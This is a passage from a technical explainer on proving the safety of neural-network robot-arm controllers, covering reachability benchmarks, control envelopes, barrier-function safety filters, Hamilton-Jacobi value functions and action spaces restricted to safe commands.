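The times in brackets are computing times. Both pendulum proofs required splitting, into 225 boxes for CROWN-Reach and 72 for JuliaReach. The violation was easy to find, because the pendulum leaves its limits within eighteen decisions when all four values start at 1.3. The organisers call the controller that failed "more robust" and the one that passed "less robust", but the first had tighter limits, so the results can't be used to rank the two.

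The tools performed very differently on the quadrotor. CORA finished the proof in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and needed 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of every uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its width.

Sasaki and colleagues found that tools solved essentially the same benchmark problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

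### The distance to a real arm

A seven-joint arm has fourteen variables (seven angles and seven speeds), while the double pendulum has four. If each variable needed as much splitting as in CROWN-Reach's pendulum proof, the number of boxes would grow from 225 to about 170 million. At the same 0.3 seconds per box, verifying one second of motion would take about 1.6 years, and each box would take longer than that because the arm's equations are much larger. The proof would still cover starting ranges of only 0.3 radians, while joint 1 of the FR3 can turn through 5.8 radians. The pendulum model also leaves out friction and sets gravity to 1, compared with 9.8 m/s² on Earth.

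The controllers in the competition have at most 12 inputs, six outputs and about a thousand units. The small reaching policy is within this range for units, but it has 17 inputs and seven outputs, more than any controller in the competition.

Reachable sets can still be useful for arms with many joints. Shen and Chou computed them for a simulated planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. They varied the joint speeds by up to 0.1 radians per second and took 0.05 seconds to bound where the hand could be. The bound was 1.8 to 2 times as wide, depending on the direction, as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Using 512 boxes reduced this to about 1.5 times and took 0.39 seconds. The true spread lies between the sampled spread and the computed bound, since samples miss the extremes. But Shen and Chou describe the arm only as acceleration-controlled and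 don't mention a neural policy, so the test may have left out the loop between network and arm that caused the false alarm at step 6.

Long time horizons are a harder obstacle than size, because the over-approximation accumulates with each step. Shen and Chou measured this effect on a quadrotor with a neural controller. At the original horizon, the median computed set had 1.9 times the volume found by sampling. At five times that horizon, it had 18.6 times the volume, excluding the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the three most important angles into eight boxes reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24%.

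The ARCH-COMP benchmark of balancing a pole on a cart was hard to verify for a similar reason. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering the required ten seconds has to cover 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to complete the proof, and only with each starting range reduced to 40% of its original width. An arm policy that acts ten times a second would reach 500 steps in 50 seconds.

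The form of the limit also affects how hard safety is to prove. No tool has solved the benchmark in which one spacecraft approaches another and its permitted speed depends on the distance between them. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved limit, since the controller and the physics are fairly simple. Arms have limits of the same kind. The braking inequality ties a joint's permitted speed to its distance from the stop, and speed and separation monitoring ties the arm's permitted speed to its distance from people.

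Contact adds another difficulty because the equations of motion change when the hand touches something. If the hand is touching the table in some states of a set but not in others, the verifier has to split the set in two and continue with different equations for each part. A peg that can touch a hole at four points has sixteen possible contact combinations, and a set may split again at every step.

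Shen and Chou avoided this when a Kuka iiwa arm pushed a T-shaped object across a table. They trained a network to predict how the object moves and computed reachable sets for the network about ten times a second. The state had five numbers, which gave the object's position and orientation and the pusher's position, so the sets don't bound the arm's joints. The sets hold for the learned model, which came from a two-dimensional simulator. They name contact and long horizons as open problems.

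### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Some policies are much easier to verify than others that do the same job, so several groups compute reachable sets during training and penalise large or unsafe ones.

In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) used reachable sets to train a controller for a simulated robot moving around obstacles on a flat floor. They first trained a network to imitate safe example motions. Then they divided the robot's possible positions and orientations into cells, computed where the robot could go from each cell, and measured how much of that set overlapped with collisions. They retrained the network with a penalty on this overlap, and subdivided cells only where overlap remained, which saved computation in open space. If some overlap was left after retraining, the method still gave a worst-case bound on it.

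Shen and Chou penalise size instead. Their training objective is

prediction or tracking error + λ · log(1 + V)

where V adds up the widths of the reachable sets over all steps and variables, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training begins with short horizons, because early in training the sets over long ones can become enormous and upset the learning. The resulting networks had much tighter reachable sets and performed only slightly worse.

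ARCH-COMP includes a direct test of this idea. Two controllers of the same design steer a simulated wheeled robot past an obstacle to a goal in six seconds. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single states, and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, a speedup of about 180 times. CROWN-Reach needed 135 seconds and 640 boxes for the first, and 22 seconds and 25 boxes for the second. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller, in 7.6 seconds. On this benchmark, the change in training reduced verification time more than a year of improvements to the tools did.

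The penalty depends on how the verifier computes its sets, and training with a crude method can make the robot slower without making it safer. In the one-joint example, a gentler policy might command 0.5(2.5 − q). With separate bounds, the width then grows by a factor of 1.05 per step instead of 1.2, so a penalty based on boxes favours the gentle policy. The exact width shrinks to 0.95 of its previous value at each step instead of 0.8, so a penalty based on zonotopes favours the original. The gentle policy takes 14 steps to halve its distance to the target, and the original takes four.

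The penalty covers only the starting states used in training, so the engineer still has to verify the final network over the whole starting region.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers one second is of limited use for an arm that works all day. Occasionally, a reachable set alone is enough to extend the proof to all later steps. If the joint in the example starts between 2.0 and 2.5, its exact set after one step runs from 2.1 to 2.5, which lies inside the starting set. Every later step must also stay inside, so the starting set is an invariant set. For larger systems, over-approximation usually makes the computed set extend outside the starting set.

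*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a different method, VerSAILLE. A person first proves, using only the physics, that a whole family of commands is safe forever. A verifier then checks that the network's commands always belong to that family.

The family is a *control envelope*, a rule that states which commands are allowed in each state. The proof uses *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. Its central formula has the form

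start → [(control; motion)*] safe

which reads: from any permitted start, after any number of rounds of control followed by motion, the system is safe. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X checks the proof.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) has a simple envelope that carries over to a joint. A car at position p must not reach zero or below, and its controller chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0. For the joint in the example, with T = 0.1 and a permitted range of 2.0 to 2.90, the matching rule is

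2.0 ≤ q + 0.1v ≤ 2.90

If the joint is in its range and the command obeys this rule, the joint moves in a straight line to a point that is also in the range, so it is safe until the next decision. The same argument applies at each later decision, so by induction the proof covers any number of them. It also covers decisions that come early, which the reachable-set recursion for steps of exactly 0.1 seconds does not.

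We now only have to check that the network's command obeys the rule in a single step, for every q from 2.0 to 2.90. Even boxes are precise enough for this if we split the range at 2.5. On the lower half, the command lies between 0 and 1.0, so the next angle is between 2.0 and 2.6. On the upper half, it lies between −0.8 and 0, so the next angle is between 2.42 and 2.90. These two boxes prove that the joint stays safe forever, whereas the step-by-step method needed 41 million boxes to prove it safe for ten seconds from a smaller starting range. Errors don't build up, because each one affects only a single step.

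VerSAILLE uses ModelPlex to automatically derive the property the network must satisfy from the envelope. The verifier then searches the invariant set for a state in which the network's command violates the envelope. If no such state exists, a theorem guarantees that the envelope's safety properties also hold for the network.

For realistic envelopes, the rule contains products and squares, such as the v²/(2b) in the braking inequality, but most network verifiers accept only linear rules. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier (they used nnenum). When nnenum finds a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original curved rule and discards it if the approximation caused it. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

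Their cruise-control example resembles a joint approaching its stop. A car closes in on another, and the gap, closing speed and maximum braking correspond to the joint's remaining range, speed and braking rate. The analysis took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation.

A harder case was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each has 270 ReLU units and is used after a different previous advice. For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved two of them safe in about 20 minutes each, leaving aside the "clear of conflict" advice. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and a near collision followed six seconds later. They also tested a network that steered an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but they found it unsafe in large parts of its input region because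 it failed in some unlikely gusts.

None of these case studies involves a robot arm. The reaching policy's 128 ReLU units are well within the size that Teuber and colleagues handled, but its 17 inputs are a problem. The aircraft networks have three inputs, and Mosaic's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. Teuber and colleagues report that Mosaic usually runs much faster than the worst case.

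Someone also has to supply the envelope. For joint limits, this is feasible when the policy commands velocities or accelerations, because the braking inequality can serve as the envelope for each joint separately. With torque commands, moving one joint pushes on the others, so the envelope has to cover all the joints together. Collision limits involve the sines and cosines of the forward kinematics, but Mosaic is built for polynomials. Collision limits also need an envelope that guarantees the arm can stop or steer away in time, whatever its configuration.

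## Barrier functions: proving that the arm can always stay safe

VerSAILLE must be given a set of states that the arm never has to leave and the commands that keep it there. A *barrier function* describes both in one formula. It is a function h of the arm's state that is negative at every unsafe state, and the states where it is zero or positive form an invariant set. A safety filter can use h to correct the commands of any policy.

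### The barrier condition

Take a joint that follows velocity commands exactly and has an upper limit of 2.90 radians. The simplest barrier function for that limit is the remaining distance, h = 2.90 − q. At every moment, the command must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the joint gets to its limit, the more slowly h may fall, and at the limit it may not fall at all. A joint that obeys this rule always has at least h₀e^(−αt) left after t seconds, where h₀ is the distance it started with. That number never reaches zero.

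Here ḣ = −u, where u is the commanded velocity, so the rule becomes u ≤ α(2.90 − q). With α = 5, the joint may move at up to 2 radians per second when q is 2.50 radians, 0.5 when q is 2.80 and 0.05 when q is 2.89. A larger α lets the joint keep its speed for longer and then slow down more sharply.

The argument assumes that the command changes continuously. If the filter instead holds each command for T seconds, the joint can travel a fraction αT of the remaining distance before the next update. With T = 0.1, this is half the remaining distance for α = 5, which is safe, but twice the remaining distance for α = 20, so the joint can hit its stop.

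A version for separate time steps avoids this problem by requiring the next value of h to be at least (1 − γ) times the current one, with γ between 0 and 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) extends this condition from the next action to a whole chunk of actions. If a gripper has 10 cm of clearance and γ is 0.2, it must have at least 8 cm after one step, 6.4 cm after two and about 0.3 cm after sixteen.

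### Changing the command as little as possible

At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which computers solve very quickly. The constraint is linear because an arm's equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so the command u enters ḣ only multiplied by known numbers. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

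When both joints of the flat arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.3 m are at 30°, the hand is at x = 0.496 m, which is 0.104 m from a wall at x = 0.60 m. The policy commands −1 rad/s at both joints, which moves the hand towards the wall at 0.72 m/s. With α = 5, the hand may approach at no more than 5 × 0.104 = 0.52 m/s. The filter makes the smallest change that meets this limit, so it commands −0.67 rad/s at the first joint and −0.81 rad/s at the second. The first joint slows more because it moves the hand further towards the wall per radian.

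This change also slows the hand's downward motion from 0.65 to 0.45 m/s, although the wall doesn't restrict motion in that direction. The hand slows because the filter minimises the change in joint velocities, while the task depends on the hand's velocity. If the filter minimises the change in the hand's velocity instead, the joints turn at −1.50 and +0.67, and the hand keeps its full downward speed. For this reason, Morton and Pavone recommend measuring the change in terms of the task. For arms with a spare joint, they add a second term for the arm's posture, because the filter can otherwise move the elbow unnecessarily.

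### Including the braking distance

With acceleration or torque commands, 2.90 − q no longer works as a barrier function. Its rate of change is −v regardless of the current command, so the filter can't affect the condition by choosing a different command.

The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance. For a joint moving towards its upper limit (v above 0) that can brake at a,

h = qₘₐₓ − q − v²/(2a)

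If u is now the commanded acceleration, then ḣ = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ −a + αah/v

With qₘₐₓ = 2.90, q = 2.80, v = 1, a = 10 and α = 5, h is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The commanded acceleration must then be at most −10 + 2.5 = −7.5 radians per second squared, so the joint has to brake at three quarters of its full rate. At the same speed in other positions, the limit is:

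| Joint angle (rad) | h | Highest permitted acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2.70 | 0.15 | −2.5 |
| 2.80 | 0.05 | −7.5 |
| 2.85 | 0 | −10 |

The largest permitted acceleration never falls below −a, because h is never negative inside the safe set. Full braking therefore always satisfies the condition, which proves that the joint can stay safe from every state in the set. Here too, a must be the worst-case braking rate.

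For collisions, the stopping distance depends on the whole arm and rarely has a simple formula. Engineers then often use a general recipe, which defines a second function

h₂ = ḣ + αh

and requires ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂h₂. The command does appear in ḣ₂. For the joint limit, h₂ = α(2.90 − q) − v, so the joint's speed must stay below α times the remaining distance.

The recipe doesn't include a check that the motors are strong enough. When h₂ is zero, the joint has to brake at αv. Morton and Pavone set both α and α₂ to 10 in all their simulations. With α at 10, a joint moving at 1 radian per second would have to brake at 10 radians per second squared, which is the FR3's acceleration limit. At its top speed of 2.62 radians per second, joint 1 would have to brake at 26 radians per second squared. Lowering α to 3.8 brings the requirement within the limit, but at top speed the joint must then start braking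 0.69 radians from its stop, about twice its braking distance.

### When no command satisfies every condition

A filter for a whole arm has many barrier functions, and the safety proof needs one command that satisfies all of their conditions. For every state x in which every hᵢ(x) is at least zero, there must be a command u within the motors' limits such that

ḣᵢ(x, u) ≥ −αᵢhᵢ(x) for every i

Barrier conditions must be checked together, because they can conflict even when each can be met alone. Suppose a velocity-controlled joint is at 2.86 radians, 0.04 from its limit, so with α = 5 it may move forward at no more than 0.2 radians per second. An object 0.04 radians behind the arm is approaching it at the equivalent of 0.5 radians per second. To satisfy the condition for the object, the joint must move forward at 0.3 radians per second or faster, so no velocity satisfies both conditions.

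Torque limits create similar conflicts. Joint 2 of the FR3 can produce 87 N·m. If gravity pulls the joint towards its limit and holding the arm up takes 40 N·m, only 47 N·m is left for braking. Braking one joint also pushes on the others, which may need their own torque to brake at the same time.

Many filters have no proof that a suitable command always exists. An engineer can add the torque limits to the quadratic program as constraints, but Morton and Pavone note that this doesn't guarantee safety unless the barrier functions also account for those limits. Otherwise, the program may have no solution at some later state. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard introduction, has a section on motor limits.

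Morton and Pavone's filter worked well on a simulated arm without this proof. It had 168 conditions: 14 joint limits, 6 limits on the hand's position, 126 on the positions of 21 spheres covering the arm, 21 for collisions and one to avoid *singularities*, configurations in which the hand can't move in some direction. A person steered the hand towards each limit in turn, and all 168 functions stayed positive. The filter ran about 1,900 times a second with the full equations of motion, and still ran 1,000 times a second when enough obstacles were added to bring the number of conditions above 400. But the test covered only particular motions, and Morton and Pavone left trials on a physical arm to future work.

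In tests of fast motions, the motors reached their torque limits, so the low-level controller couldn't follow every safe velocity command. This contradicts the common assumption that it can. The hand stayed in its permitted region but strayed from its straight path. A filter that worked directly with torques kept the hand both safe and on its path.

### Verifying a learned barrier

Good barrier functions are hard to design by hand, so many researchers train a neural network to act as one. Training rewards the network for being positive at safe sample states, being negative at unsafe ones, and satisfying the barrier condition. Wang points out in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this checks the network only at the sample points. The barrier condition could still fail between them.

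The tools for bounding a policy's output can close this gap. The verifier has to prove that h is negative at every unsafe state, and that wherever h is zero or positive, some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition. The safe set is usually curved, but tools such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes of inputs. Li and colleagues explain that the engineer can use such a tool to prove that, for every state in a surrounding box, either h is negative or the condition holds. Because ḣ depends on the network's gradient, the tool also has to bound that gradient, which it does by adding the gradient calculation to the network as extra steps.

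Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, developed a method specifically for this problem:

1. They divide the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions.
2. On each piece, they bound the network and its gradient between linear functions, and do the same for the equations of motion.
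3. They combine these into a lower bound on the barrier condition under the best permitted command. Finding that command is easy, because the best choice for each motor is always one end of its range.
4. If the bound proves the condition, or h is certainly negative, the piece passes. If the condition certainly fails somewhere, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise they split the piece along its longest edge and try again.

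The method was far faster than dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. It verified one network in 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, and took 25 and 145 seconds on two others where dReal timed out. But even the largest system, a pole balanced on a cart, had only four state variables. The slowest check in the study needed 3.03 million pieces and took 36 minutes on an old consumer graphics card.

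An arm has many more variables. If four variables need three million pieces, the same amount of splitting per variable gives about 220 billion pieces for the seven angles of a velocity-controlled arm. Checking them at the same rate would take almost five years. Torque control involves fourteen variables and about 5 × 10²² pieces, too many for any computer to check. These figures are rough because some variables need less splitting than others, but faster hardware alone won't be enough. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) instead uses a condition for ReLU networks that holds exactly when the barrier is valid, and reports its greatest advantage over earlier methods in high-dimensional systems.

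Learned barriers are most attractive for collision avoidance, where there is no simple barrier formula like the one for joint limits. But collision avoidance involves the whole arm, so these barriers are also the hardest to verify.

Wang also used the verifier during training. Wherever the verifier couldn't prove the condition, the method added training samples from that region and retrained the network. On a pendulum, this produced a verified barrier with a larger safe set than earlier learned barriers had. A larger safe set means the filter interferes less often.

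The proof covers only states inside the box that the verifier searched. If the safe set touches an edge of that box, for example at the highest speed considered, the arm's state could leave the box there and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The proof also depends on the equations of motion being right. *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to allow for errors in them. Its learned barrier function, h, uses an approximate model of contact to let a simulated robot push through crowded objects without tipping any of them by more than 15°. If the model's prediction of an object's next state is off by at most ε, and h changes by at most L per unit of that error, the safety condition needs an extra margin of Lε. With an error of up to 5 mm and L = 2 per metre, the margin is 0.01. For a learned contact model, someone still has to prove that the error never exceeds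 ε.

### Barrier filters on vision-language-action models

A barrier filter needs obstacle positions as numbers, but a vision-language-action model works from camera images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a filter that extracts these positions separately. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates that object, and depth measurements from two viewpoints give points on its surface. AEGIS fits one ellipsoid around these points and another around the robot's hand. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Solving the quadratic program takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

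They tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, with household objects placed near the target or directly in the arm's path.

| Policy | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, hand position only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, hand position only | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, position and rotation | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, position and rotation | 68.9% | 67.5% |

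Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle if the system picks the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Yet between 22% and 31% of the filtered episodes had a collision. The vision-language model sometimes chose the wrong object or the detector misplaced it. AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre as probable noise, which could cut off the handle of a jug. The filter protects only the hand, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

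In one plotted run, h stayed positive throughout, which confirms that the quadratic program kept the ellipsoids apart. But h measures the distance between the ellipsoids, so it can stay positive while the hand strikes a part of the object that sticks out of its ellipsoid.

On average, the filter helped the robot complete its tasks, because the unfiltered policy often knocked over objects that then blocked its target. But on the longest tasks with rotation, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour can take the arm to positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, where the policy may behave erratically. In two tasks on a physical Panda, the filtered policy avoided obstacles that the unfiltered policy hit, but the paper gives no collision rates for these runs.

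Moving obstacles require a barrier function that depends on time as well as on the arm's state, as in *VLPSA*. The function's rate of change includes the obstacle's motion, so the filter needs a measurement of the obstacle's velocity or a bound on it.

### Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

There is a systematic way to find the largest possible safe set. For each state, suppose that the arm responds as well as its motors allow, and record the smallest clearance that still occurs at any later time:

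V(x) = max over commands of (min over future times of the clearance)

The *Hamilton-Jacobi value function* V, named after the type of differential equation it solves, is zero or positive at states from which the arm can stay safe and negative at states from which a collision is unavoidable.

For the single joint, the best response is full braking, and the joint then travels another v²/(2a) before stopping. The smallest remaining distance to the limit is therefore qₘₐₓ − q − v²/(2a), which is the barrier function that includes the braking distance. That function describes every state from which the joint can still stay within its limit.

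Most systems have no such formula, so the standard method computes V on a grid of states. With 50 values per variable, the grid has 2,500 points for two variables, 312 million for five, and about 6 × 10²³ for the fourteen variables of a torque-controlled arm. Wang puts the practical limit at about five variables.

In *NeHMO*, Chen, Kingston and Qureshi (2026) trained a neural network to approximate V for robot arms that share a workspace. For each arm, the method assumes that every other arm is trying to hit it. The network learns only the difference between V and the current distance between the arms, which is easier than learning V directly. Each arm plans about 25 times a second, choosing motions that the network predicts will keep it safe.

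In 100 simulated trials with two six-joint UR5 arms, 2% ended in a collision, compared with 34% when the arms did not account for each other. The rate was 5% with three arms and 8% with five. In a harder test, a UR5 using the method worked next to a different arm that did not account for it, and 39% of trials ended in a collision. The network could not have prevented all of these collisions, because the other arm could hit the UR5's fixed base.

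An exact V would guarantee safety from every state where it is positive, as long as the model was right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using a neural network loses this guarantee. They could compare their networks with exact solutions only on systems with three and four variables, where the average error was about 0.01. For the two UR5 arms, with twelve variables, they had no exact solution. The distance between the arms also came from a trained network. Their planner requires safety for only 0.3 seconds after each planned motion, so even a perfect network wouldn't have shown that the arms could stay safe forever. They suggest certifying the network after training or using conformal prediction to choose a safety margin.

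### A certificate for policies that settle at a goal

The value function is much easier to compute if the policy is fixed and always ends at a known goal. A *dynamical-system policy* assigns a velocity to every position of the hand, and its design guarantees that every motion converges to one goal. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, use this guarantee to check the whole future motion.

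Because the policy leaves no choice of command, there is nothing to maximise. The computer follows the policy's motion from the current state and records the smallest clearance along the way:

V(x) = min over future times of the clearance

The safety check can also stop after a finite time. Suppose the hand starts 0.50 m from the goal and moves straight toward it at a speed, in metres per second, equal to the remaining distance in metres. After ln(0.50/0.01) ≈ 3.9 seconds, the hand is within 1 cm of the goal and stays there. If there are no obstacles within that 1 cm, checking the first 3.9 seconds also covers all later times.

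If a sphere of radius 5 cm sits halfway to the goal, with its centre 3 cm from the hand's straight path, the hand would run into it. V is therefore already −2 cm, although the hand is still 20 cm from the sphere. If the centre is 8 cm from the path instead, V is 3 cm and the filter does nothing, even as the hand passes close by. A filter based on the current distance may slow or deflect this safe motion.

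Vats and colleagues prove that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set from which the unmodified policy stays safe. From some of the remaining states, a filter could still steer the arm around the obstacle. If V is negative, the filter changes the velocity so that V rises towards zero, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the hand avoids the obstacle in the meantime. Vats and colleagues therefore add a second condition on the hand's current distance from the obstacle.

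Combining the two conditions also fixes a common fault of distance-based filters. If the policy steers the arm straight at an obstacle, such a filter cancels the forward motion and the arm stops there permanently. The condition on V rules out standing still, because the policy's motion from that point would still hit the obstacle, so the hand moves off sideways. With two conditions, there may again be no single velocity that satisfies both. Vats and colleagues argue that there is one at such a stopping point, but they set no limit on the arm's speed in their argument.

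Neither the V filter nor a distance-based filter allowed a collision when both were tested with the same policies on a physical Franka Research 3 arm near a fixed spherical obstacle.

| Task | Filter | Correction began before closest approach | Share of time active | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a bottle on a shelf | V | 2.12 s | 6.7% | 163 |
| | Distance | 0.11 s | 9.5% | 460 |
| Pouring | V | 1.11 s | 23.9% | 281 |
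| | Distance | 0.12 s | 32.2% | 1,104 |
| Laying down a plate | V | 0.86 s | 20.5% | 85 |
| | Distance | 0.12 s | 13.9% | 92 |

The V filter acted much earlier and moved the arm more smoothly, although it was active for longer in the plate task. The guarantee for the physical arm is weaker than the theorem because the software checked only the hand's position, not the other links. It also checked clearance only at sample times along the predicted motion, so it could miss a collision between samples. For policies whose motion has no formula, the researchers also tested a version in which a neural network estimates V. An error in that network could hide a collision.

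In another test, a person moved the sphere into the arm's path by hand, and the arm steered around it in both tasks shown. A motion-capture system measured the sphere's position 100 times a second, and the filter recomputed V each time as if the sphere would stay where it was. The theorem doesn't cover moving obstacles, so a fast enough sphere could still hit the arm.

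## Restricting the actions the policy can choose

An engineer can define the policy's outputs so that every possible output stands for a safe command, rather than using a barrier filter to correct commands after the policy has chosen them. The limits then hold even for an untrained network, so the network needs no verification and the proof only has to cover the formula that turns outputs into commands.

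### A safe range of accelerations for each joint

Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, built joint limits into the actions in this way. Their network outputs one number m between −1 and 1 for each joint. At each decision, the software computes the lowest and highest accelerations from which the joint can still meet its angle, speed, acceleration and jerk limits forever. It then commands

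a = a_low + ½(1 + m)(a_high − a_low)

Suppose a joint has an upper limit of 2.90 radians and can accelerate or brake at up to 10 radians per second squared, and the policy makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. This example ignores the jerk limit to simplify the arithmetic, so the joint holds each acceleration for a full step. The joint is at 2.60 radians and turning towards its limit at 1 radian per second.

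To find a_high, suppose the joint accelerates at a for one step, brakes fully in the second and comes to rest at the end of the third. Over the three steps it travels 0.15 + 0.02a radians. It has 0.30 radians left, so a can be at most 7.5. The permitted range is −10 to 7.5, and an output of m = 0.6 gives an acceleration of 4.0. If the network outputs m = 1 every time, the joint moves as follows:

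| Time (s) | Angle (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Permitted acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.600 | 1.00 | −10 to 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.738 | 1.75 | −10 only |
| 0.2 | 2.863 | 0.75 | −10 to −7.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.900 | 0 | −10 to 0 |

At 0.1 seconds the range contains only one acceleration, so the network has no choice. The range is never empty, because the software allowed the earlier acceleration of 7.5 only after finding a way to stop afterwards. An acceleration of 7.9 would also have kept the joint within its limit, but the joint would have reached the limit between two decisions and swung back. Kiemel and Kröger avoid such oscillations by making the joint reach the limit exactly when a decision is made.

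With a jerk limit, the acceleration changes gradually from one decision to the next, and the calculation has four stages:

1. Assume that braking builds up as fast as the jerk limit allows. Find when it reaches full strength, and round that time up to the next decision.
2. With that time fixed, find when the joint would come to rest at its limit, and round up again.
3. Find when the braking has to start easing off, and move that time to a decision too.
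4. Solve for the highest acceleration that fits this schedule.

The software does a similar calculation for each of the other limits and uses the smallest result as a_high. A mirror-image calculation gives a_low. The whole process took 111 microseconds per joint for each decision, or about 0.8 milliseconds for seven joints.

Kiemel and Kröger tested the method on a simulated seven-joint KUKA iiwa arm. The task was to move every joint as fast as possible, which pushes the joints against their limits. They compared the method with a soft penalty, which gradually reduces the reward once a joint passes half of its limit, and a hard penalty, which sets the reward to zero when a joint breaks a limit. Each figure comes from 1,000 trajectories.

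| Training method | Trajectories with a violation (240 decisions/s) | Trajectories with a violation (20 decisions/s) | Average speed, as a share of the limit (240 / 20 decisions/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 0% | 0% | 0.91 / 0.88 |
| Soft penalty | 8.0% | 1.2% | 0.51 / 0.44 |
| Hard penalty | 52.7% | 41.5% | 0.71 / 0.58 |

The penalties also made the arm slower, because they taught it to stay away from limits that it had to approach to move fast.

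The calculation works at any decision rate, and some tasks need a low rate. In a simulated task of keeping a ball still on a plate, the policy succeeded in 99.4% of episodes at 20 decisions a second and in 0.5% at 240. Kiemel and Kröger also ran a ball-balancing policy on a real arm at 20 decisions a second.

The guarantee covers only the commanded motion, so the limits in the formula still need a margin for tracking error. The guarantee also treats each joint separately, so it doesn't rule out collisions or excessive torque. In *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021), a simulated two-armed robot with joint-limited actions still had collisions in 64.8% of episodes. A single arm with its torque limits lowered by 40% exceeded them in 52.3% of episodes. Both figures fell to zero when the software simulated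 each motion in advance and braked the robot if the motion was unsafe.

### Moving along the constraints

A method called ATACOM handles joint, workspace and collision limits together. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state, and add a variable μ for the room that is left:

k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

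The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and every point on it is safe. ATACOM allows only motion along this surface. It also sets the rate of change of μ to α(μ) times a second, virtual command. The function α is zero when μ is zero, so μ changes more slowly as it approaches zero.

For a velocity-controlled joint with a limit of 2.90 radians, μ = 2.90 − q. The joint's motion and the change in μ have to cancel out, which leaves only one direction to move in. If the policy outputs a velocity w, the joint receives

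u = w · α/√(1 + α²)

With α = e^(10μ) − 1, the joint moves at 99.9% of the requested speed when it is 0.30 radians from its limit, 86% at 0.10 and 10% at 0.01. The same factor slows a joint that is moving away from its limit, whereas a barrier filter would pass that command unchanged. The software never sets μ below a small tolerance, so the joint doesn't get stuck at the limit. When the hand approaches a wall, only its motion towards or away from the wall slows, so it can still slide along the wall at full speed.

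The full formula for the joint command u and the virtual command u_μ is

(u, u_μ) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Bw

The first term cancels ψ, the change in the constraints that would happen without any command, for example because an obstacle is approaching. The middle term pulls the arm back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit, where c = k + μ measures the violation and λ sets the strength of the correction. The last term turns the policy's output w into motion along the surface. J⁺ gives the smallest command that produces a required change. Computing the command takes only matrix arithmetic, while a barrier filter must solve an optimization problem at every step.

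Liu and colleagues prove that the state stays on the surface, or returns to it from nearby, if the constraints are known and smooth, the motors can produce the required command, and the limits that the arm is touching are independent of each other. Because of the last condition, the proof covers a seven-joint arm only when it is at no more than seven limits at once. If the model of the arm is slightly wrong, the theorem bounds the size of a violation but doesn't rule one out.

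As with a barrier filter, the proof assumes that the command changes continuously, so the joint can overshoot its limit if updates are too slow. For the joint with the 2.90 limit and a requested speed of 2 radians per second, 10 updates a second are too few, but 60 are enough.

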